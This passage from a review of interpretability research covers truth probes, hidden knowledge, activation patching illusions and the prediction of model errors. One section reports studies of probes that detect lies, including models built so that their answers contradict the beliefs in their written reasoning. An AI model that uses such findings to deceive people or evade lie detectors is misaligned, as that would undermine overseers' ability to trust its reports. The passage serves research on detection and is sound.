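where *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If *D* is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.59 for false ones after steering, the effect is 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. That was the actual effect in the 13B model when θ came from statements about cities and the test used Spanish words. Subtracting θ from true statements had an effect of 0.97.

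Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression to fit another direction to the same data. It classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. The direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it predicted truth poorly overall. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so successful steering on that set shows that a direction influences the TRUE/FALSE answer, but not that it represents truth.

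Language models may encode truth because it helps them predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A one-layer transformer trained on such text first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

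### Why "not" reversed the early probes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failure with two directions instead of one. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the activation related to truth is

$$h \approx t\,(g + p\,q),$$

where *g* is a general truth direction and *q* is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. A probe with weights *w* computes *t*(*w*·*g* + *p* *w*·*q*). Suppose that training on plain sentences gives *w*·*g* = 1 and *w*·*q* = 2. The score is then 3*t* for plain sentences, which is always right, and −*t* for negated ones, which is always wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence lets a probe find *g* by itself.

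A classifier built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements. It was also 95% accurate at detecting lies that Llama 3 8B told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In a discussion of the work, a reader asked whether *g* might be a mixture of narrower features that would diverge on new kinds of text. *Truth is Universal* replied that nobody could rule this out without testing many more kinds.

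Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements, but up to layer 10 it labelled nearly all negated ones the wrong way round. In layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two directions therefore seem to describe a stage in the model's processing, and the early failures may have depended partly on the layer.

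### New tasks, longer conversations and false beliefs

The same study tested how well truth probes trained on simpler statements work on harder ones. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUC of 0.57 on these, close to guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge these statements correctly when asked, so some of the failures may reflect the model's own limits.

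Other probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained such probes on seven sets of questions. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but not between these and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions, and the more their directions differed, the worse they tended to transfer. A probe trained on six sets together did not work well on the seventh.

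Truth probes do transfer in some cases. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, but training on more than one dataset improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements transferred well to logical variations of them, but less well to question answering. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones.

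The hardest cases for a lie detector are those in which the speaker's beliefs are false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, tested eight probes on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation suggests that this might happen because predicting a conspiracy theorist's next sentence requires tracking what the theorist believes.

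*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) built 13 models whose answers contradict the beliefs shown in their written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these. A second model, given the written reasoning, still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

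### Answers a model never gives

A narrower claim is that a model can encode the answer to a particular question without giving it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. Knowledge is "hidden" if the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score.

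Researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma seems to have confused the bus with BMW's B58 engine.

| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
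| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Across all the questions, the probe's score for knowledge was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

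The probe had one advantage over the three output-based scores, because Gekhman and colleagues trained only the probe on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, such as who wrote a book or who is married to whom. The probe can't have memorised the test answers, so the information that distinguishes Volvo from BMW must come from the model. But a classifier trained on the model's output probabilities with the same labels might have performed closer to the probe.

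### Matching words to tasks

Each prompt in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) randomly pairs eight nouns with eight action words, as in "lantern: fold", adds 64 random tokens, then asks for the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't answer from facts stored in training.

On questions that the models got wrong, a linear probe on the last position found the right action word about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 small and medium-sized open models that ranged from 8% to 65%. A random choice among the eight action words would be right 12.5% of the time. The team also asked about each of the eight nouns in turn while leaving the list of pairs unchanged. The probe gave the matching action word about half the time on average, and 71% of the time for Pythia-1.4B. A probe that picked out the most recent action word, or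 any word present in the prompt, would be right 12.5% of the time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed the effect through the training of Pythia-1.4B, whose developers released copies from many stages. They used six pairs per prompt. To test whether the probe's answer could change the model's, they altered the activation at the last position:

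$$h' = h + 0.5\,\|h\|\,u,$$

where *u* is a direction of length 1 pointing from the model's answer towards the target answer. The table combines two sets of trials, which is why the numbers of errors differ.

| Training step | Probe right on model's errors | Errors repaired, correct answer as target | Errors repaired, probe's answer as target | Errors repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
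| 1,000 | 75 of 330 | 9 of 324 | 3 of 324 | 5 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 74 of 321 | 239 of 298 | 56 of 298 | 12 of 298 |
| 143,000 (final) | 225 of 272 | 241 of 271 | 174 of 271 | 21 of 271 |

By the end of training, the probe identified the correct answer on 83% of the model's errors, and steering towards the probe's answer corrected 64% of those errors. Steering in a random direction of the same size corrected 8%. Steering towards the probe's answer spoiled few correct answers, so accuracy on all trials rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer already worked well, but the probe seldom identified that answer. The probe's improvement could therefore explain much of the later gain from steering, although the saved records do not link the probe's accuracy to the effect of steering on individual trials.

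In the earlier study, steering raised accuracy in all eight models tested, but by only 4 percentage points in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where it repaired just 18% of errors even with the correct target. Successful steering also does not show that the unaltered model uses the same direction.

### A probe that is right on every error

These results seem to show that the model has the answer and loses it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a tiny counterexample to that inference. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's final activation *R* contain it exactly. The model's scores for answers 0 and 1 are

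$$R = Z, \qquad S = (0,\; Z - 2).$$

The model's scores for the answers 0 and 1 are (0, −2) when *Z* is 0 and (0, −1) when *Z* is 1. It outputs the answer with the higher score, so it always answers 0 and is wrong whenever *Z* is 1. A probe on *R* gets all of these cases right, but a classifier trained on the scores would do just as well, because the second score differs with *Z*. The information needed to answer correctly is therefore still present in the scores, and the error comes from how the model chooses between them.

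The example also shows that looking at errors alone can mislead. With two possible answers, a rule that always contradicts the model is right on every error without any information about the question. With six candidates, contradicting the model helps much less, and it can't explain a probe that is right 83% of the time.

A fair test must therefore train a classifier on the output scores as well as on the activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final activation and another on its scores for the 25 possible action words, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On 193 errors from the final checkpoint, the activation classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the score classifier 18.1%. Their log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, differed by only 0.007, well within the margin of error. At step 1,000, the score classifier's log loss was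 clearly lower.

This is a weak test, as Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge, with only 20 training examples per action word. Both classifiers did about as badly as choosing at random among the six words in the prompt (16.7% accuracy), so neither extracted much information that could have revealed a difference. The test also starts from the final activation, whereas the successful probes used whichever layer worked best, so the answer could still become harder to read between that layer and the last one. The result removes the support for the claim that the output scores lack the answer, but it doesn't show that they contain all of it.

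Their other experiments show that such a gap can easily mislead. When six models tracked the value of a variable through a Python program, a probe often found the right value when the models answered wrongly, but it never did better than the models' own output scores. In a task about objects moving between boxes, the probe was much better at recovering an object's first location, which was given in the prompt, than its final one.

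### Hidden competence or an added classifier

Chen and colleagues' question, "Does S understand T?", is useful here because a model and a model with a probe attached are different systems. If the only evidence is that a trained probe gives the right answer to some questions the model gets wrong, the competence may belong to the model and probe together.

The binding results support a stronger claim: Pythia-1.4B is better at matching words to tasks than its answers suggest, at least in prompts of this kind. Following a change of noun requires looking up which action word belongs to that noun. A linear probe reading a single position could hardly do that alone, so the model must have done most of the lookup. Steering shows that the later layers can turn the result into a correct answer. In the earlier study, probes fitted once also remained useful for spotting errors when the nouns and action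 words were new, but the probe's accuracy on errors in Pythia-1.4B was much lower when a later instruction changed a pairing.

The case for a general sense of truth is weaker, because many truth probes stop working when the task, layer or speaker changes. A probe that needs new labels for every task may be learning a different cue each time.

Sometimes a better question can reveal the missing knowledge without a probe. In all of Gekhman and colleagues' comparisons, asking a model whether each proposed answer was true gave a better ranking of the answers than using the model's probability of generating them. For Llama, the probe did only slightly better than this method, so much of the knowledge that looked hidden was available from the model's outputs.

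## Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Steering Pythia-1.4B towards the right action word more than doubled its accuracy, but this didn't show that the unaltered model uses the steering direction. An intervention can change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. This matters because researchers usually rely on interventions to make up for the weakness of probes.

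### Swapping one variable

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use activation patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Each patch, which they call an interchange intervention, copies activations from the network's run on one input (the "source") into its run on another (the "base"). The algorithm predicts the answer after each swap.

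One of their examples is a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and answers "true" if the two add up to more than 1.8. It is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose that *h*₁ stores the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should change the answer to "true". But the source's *h*₁ is 0.60 and the base's *h*₂ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

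The coordinate *h*₁ holds only part of the information because the network has rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the activation back, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm and decide how many dimensions each of its variables may occupy. The search then adjusts the rotation step by step until swapping those dimensions gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, as often as possible. For a variable that occupies a single direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

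$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the algorithm and the network agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps}}.$$

A high value can still mislead. In the tiny network, a base and a source can be paired in 16 ways, and swapping *h*₁ alone gives the predicted answer in 15 of them (94%). But the algorithm's answer is "false" in 12 of the 16, so most swaps are easy to get right.

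Even perfect accuracy on an intervention test leaves room for doubt about what a subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Interventions on the subspace were 100% accurate, but it contained separate representations of the two words rather than a representation of the relation between them.

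### The illusion in two numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the search can find a direction that the model does not use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but no later part of the network uses it. The second drives the output but is 0 on every normal input. If the model responds to the concept, it must therefore do so by some other route.

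Now patch along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from a source with activation (1, 0) into a base with activation (−1, 0). Their projections onto the diagonal are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The patch has used the difference in *a* to switch on *b*, creating an activation that no normal input produces. An experimenter who looks only at outputs will wrongly conclude that the diagonal stores the concept.

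Other swaps show the problem. Copying only *a* gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output. Copying only *b* replaces 0 with 0. Copying the whole activation also gives (1, 0), so the full swap doesn't change the output, although the earlier partial swap does.

Transformers can have many directions like *a*. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so changes along at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output.

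### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes very little.

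The team searched for a direction carrying the signal in two places. One was the expanded activation inside that MLP. The other was the running total after layer 8, to which every earlier component has added its output. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model answer "John". If *D* is the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, the effect is

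$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the team patched | Effect | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction from the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Running total: direction from the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
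| Running total: only the part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Running total: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Copying the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the running total, all three patches reversed the model's preference. The direction found there was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

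The MLP result held on test sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting does not explain it. When the team replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding a direction that works is very weak evidence that the trained MLP has.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT2-XL. Patching a single direction from "The Colosseum is in" could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35,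 ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to changing the activation along one direction, and that such a change can open a pathway the model did not use before. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stored the fact.

### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, obtained nearly the same results for GPT-2 Small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, with accuracy of about 70% in the running total and 4% in the MLP. But they rejected the word "illusion", arguing that these are ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many numbers. They argue that different inputs will naturally produce differences along directions that later layers ignore.

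They also argue that removing the part of a direction that cannot affect the output is a bad test, because it can reject a genuine direction. In their example, the original paper's toy network turns an input *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries *x*, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along only that part gives 1.8.

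But this result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length 1 before patching. Doing so here gives 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because its effective part points the same way, so the test cannot separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction as artificial in their toy example, since rotating the three numbers would exchange the roles of the two directions. The question therefore has to be settled by experiments on real models.

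Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% for the MLP as a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher accuracies, such as 85%. They add that the effect measure can exaggerate. If the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured effect would be about 50%, although the model's answer would not change. In GPT-2 Small, however, *D* is normally about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and an effect of 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1. This change is substantial but rarely enough to alter the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often share a signal, and three effects of this size would be enough to alter it.

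The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. The team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may only make the model return the source's answer and probably would not work for other facts.

The MLP result could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals about the names that normally cancel out, and that the patch reveals one by disturbing the other. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs held signals that cancelled almost perfectly. The experiment with random weights supports them, since training cannot have put a signal in those weights.

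For practical work, they recommend searching for directions in the running total, because everything earlier components contribute at that position must pass through it. They also suggest checking which part of a direction varies across normal inputs. In the MLP, the part that doesn't affect the output separated the two name orders much more clearly than the part that does.

The edits to Othello-GPT are less exposed to this problem. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from a probe trained to recognise the board. Such a probe is unlikely to include a number like *b*, because a number that never varies does little to distinguish one board from another. Distributed alignment search optimises the effect on the output directly, so it will include such a number whenever that improves the effect.

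### One neuron with several meanings

Interpreting a neuron without intervening can produce a different illusion. A common method is to find the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

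Annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they activated a neuron most strongly. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and 14% of the random lists. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences. Random directions in the activation space also gave a pattern in 82% of cases, so finding a pattern for a neuron was no evidence that the neuron had a special role.

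Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences, and a different cluster in each collection.

Words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in 27.0% of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but in only 7.4% of pairs in both. If trends in the two collections were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 6.1% (0.270 × 0.227). Some neurons may still encode a general concept, but a single collection isn't enough to identify them.

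### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, but the simplified version may match the original only on familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the opening ones. They were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

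The team then simplified the second attention step, which compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier positions to attend to. Reducing these vectors to four dimensions left almost all predictions unchanged on arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's, which were still nearly always right. Relying on the simplified model would therefore have led researchers to underestimate how well the original handles new arrangements.

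Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made each position attend only to its best match. This version closely reproduced the original's behaviour on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have hidden some of the original's failures.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict computer code, especially when a prediction required one exact feature of the context. Simplification did less harm when many local clues pointed to the next character. A match on familiar inputs is therefore a poor predictor of a match on unfamiliar ones, particularly for the rule-like tasks that claims about understanding often concern.

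### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which can only mix an activation's numbers linearly. A more flexible map could capture information that some networks store in non-linear ways. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

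The swap now has the form

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big),$$

where φ is any reversible function. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to compute the algorithm's steps in order.
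- The network gives the right answers.

The result holds roughly because the map φ can do the computation itself, much as an overly powerful probe can. If every input has its own activation, an unlimited φ can identify the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variables and place them in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse of φ can map the result to an activation that leads to the required answer.

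The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained one. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on a task that requires completing sentences with the right name. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was essentially 100% even for models with random weights. The map also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task.

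Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a network stores a variable. When a small network compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in its early layers but much worse in the third. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Two results suggest ways to limit the problem. The map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from its training data, so it had not found a general mechanism. And in the 410-million-weight model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress during training fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the information is stored linearly, but they have no general way to decide how complex a map should be. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may perform part of the task themselves.

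Méloux and colleagues fitted two different algorithms to the same tiny XOR network. They describe the general strategy as choosing an algorithm and then searching for where in the network it runs. The danger is that a sufficiently free search will always find a match, even if the network doesn't run that algorithm.

### Random networks and narrower claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends extending the random-weight comparison from probes to other interpretability methods, including interventions. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once.

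To check an intervention, researchers would also repeat any search or training on the random network. They can also use a partly trained copy, or randomise only one part of the network to test whether a result depends on what that part learned. These comparisons would give researchers reason to doubt both the direction in GPT-2's MLP and the flexible maps, since each worked with random weights.

According to the paper, comparison with random networks is a low bar. It would not have exposed the simplified bracket models, which matched the trained model on familiar strings. It also cannot distinguish between two explanations that both pass it. If too many explanations fit the same observations, the paper recommends restricting which kinds are allowed. If a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

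The other remedy is to claim less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state exactly what quantity they want to know, then check whether their evidence can determine it. Using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests, they distinguish evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case.

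| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The same change would work on other requests |

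By this standard, the experiment on GPT-2's MLP supports the claim that patching one direction weakens the model's preference for the right name in sentences of this kind, but not the claim that the MLP supplies the information the model uses to choose the name.

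## Predicting a model's errors on altered inputs

If researchers have found the mechanism behind a model's answers, they should be able to use it to predict when the model will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the correct answer, then compared how well output-based and internal methods could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Most of their results are for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

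They used five tasks:

- **Names:** find the name that appears only once in a sentence about two people, one of whom gives the other something.
- **Price range:** say whether an item's price lies between two others.
- **Countries:** name the country a city is in.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
- **Harry Potter:** pretend not to know the books when asked where a passage comes from.

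The team fitted each predictor on ordinary prompts and tested it on both ordinary and altered ones. Each task had two alterations, such as writing the names in Chinese or adding typing errors. The team chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy so that there would be errors to predict. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and each method's score is an AUC.

### Four ways to predict an error

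The simplest method uses the model's confidence in its own words. If *c*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token of its answer, confidence is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log c_i.$$

An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16, and one with 0.6 and 0.5 scores −0.60, so the second is more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues tried four versions of this score. They used either the first few tokens or only those that state the answer, each with two settings for how sharply the model's probabilities separate likely tokens from unlikely ones.

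A correctness probe is a linear probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Researchers usually read the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model starts its answer there.

The other two methods start from a proposed mechanism. The one for the names task has one key variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed GPT-2 results, locates the part of the activation that controls this variable. Value probing then trains a classifier to read the variable's value from that part and uses the probability of the most likely value as its score. A probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests that the model computed the position cleanly, while 0.55 suggests that it didn't.

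Counterfactual simulation also uses that part of the activation, but copies it into the model's runs on other prompts to see whether the model then gives the expected answers. Both mechanism-based methods can be fitted on correct answers alone, but the correctness probe also needs examples of mistakes.

### Checking a price

Suppose the altered prompt asks whether an item costing £7 is between £5 and £10, where the ordinary prompts used dollars. The proposed mechanism makes two checks:

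$$P = [\text{price} > \text{lower bound}], \qquad Q = [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}],$$

and answers "yes" only if both are true. The researchers found the first check in layers 8 to 10 and the second in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

If the model used the mechanism to answer "yes" to the £7 prompt, both checks must have come out true. To test *P*, researchers can take an ordinary prompt that the model correctly answers "no" and for which only *P* is false, such as a $6 item and a range of $8 to $12. They then overwrite the part that holds *P* with its counterpart from the £7 prompt, which should change the answer to "yes". They can test *Q* the same way with a $9 item and a range of $2 to $6, for which only *Q* is false.

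The score is the share of such swaps that give the expected answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{expected answer}\big].$$

If nine of ten swaps for *P* produce "yes", that check scores 0.9. If the pound sign had disrupted the comparison, the copied values would be less clear and more of the swaps would fail. The choice of ordinary prompts matters because the model seems to answer "no" without using *Q* when *P* is false, so we learn nothing by copying *Q* into such a prompt.

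To work out the expected answer, the researcher needs a value for each check in the £7 prompt. Huang and colleagues allow the researcher to infer these values from either the model's answer or the prompt itself. Using the model's answer can miss a confident mistake, because a model that wrongly treats £7 as below £5 will answer "no", and the swaps will also produce "no". Using the prompt can catch this mistake, but the researcher is then using the correct answer to predict whether the model is correct. On a task this simple, it would be easier to compare the model's answer with the correct one directly.

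### Ordinary prompts

The first table gives the results on ordinary prompts. Where Huang and colleagues tried several versions of a method, both this table and the next use the best version for each row. This favours confidence, which had the most versions.

| Task | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
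| Price range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Countries | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |

Counterfactual simulation averages 0.907 and the last-token probe averages 0.883, so knowing the mechanism helps little here. A probe can do well by using anything that tends to accompany mistakes in the training examples.

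### Altered prompts

The differences are much larger on altered prompts. The next table covers seven of the ten alterations.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Price range: pounds instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Countries: labels in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
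| Countries: both examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: extra option that names an answer | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its average advantage in this table is about 0.10 over the best version of confidence in each row. That comparison favours confidence, since nobody could know in advance which version would work best.

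The choice of tokens made a large difference on the longer Harry Potter passages. Confidence gave the best result, an AUC of 0.931, when it used only the tokens that state the answer, but reached only 0.626 when it used the first few tokens. On the reworded request the order reversed, with 0.491 for the answer tokens and 0.739 for the first few, so neither version did well on both.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation was also small on MMLU, where the researchers knew only part of the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only step they could identify across all of them was choosing a position in the list of options. The model may carry out that step correctly even when it gets the algebra wrong.

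Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of correctness probe at the location of the key variable, which separates the effect of location from that of the swapping procedure. With Chinese names, the probe's AUC was 0.806 there and 0.607 at the last token. When they rewrote the names task as a short story followed by a question, the scores were 0.665 and 0.444. Across the names, price and country tasks, the probe at the variable's location outperformed the last-token probe on all six alterations, although on ordinary prompts it did so only for names. This is good evidence that, under changed conditions, information the model uses predicts correctness better than information that only correlates with its mistakes.

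### Where confidence breaks down

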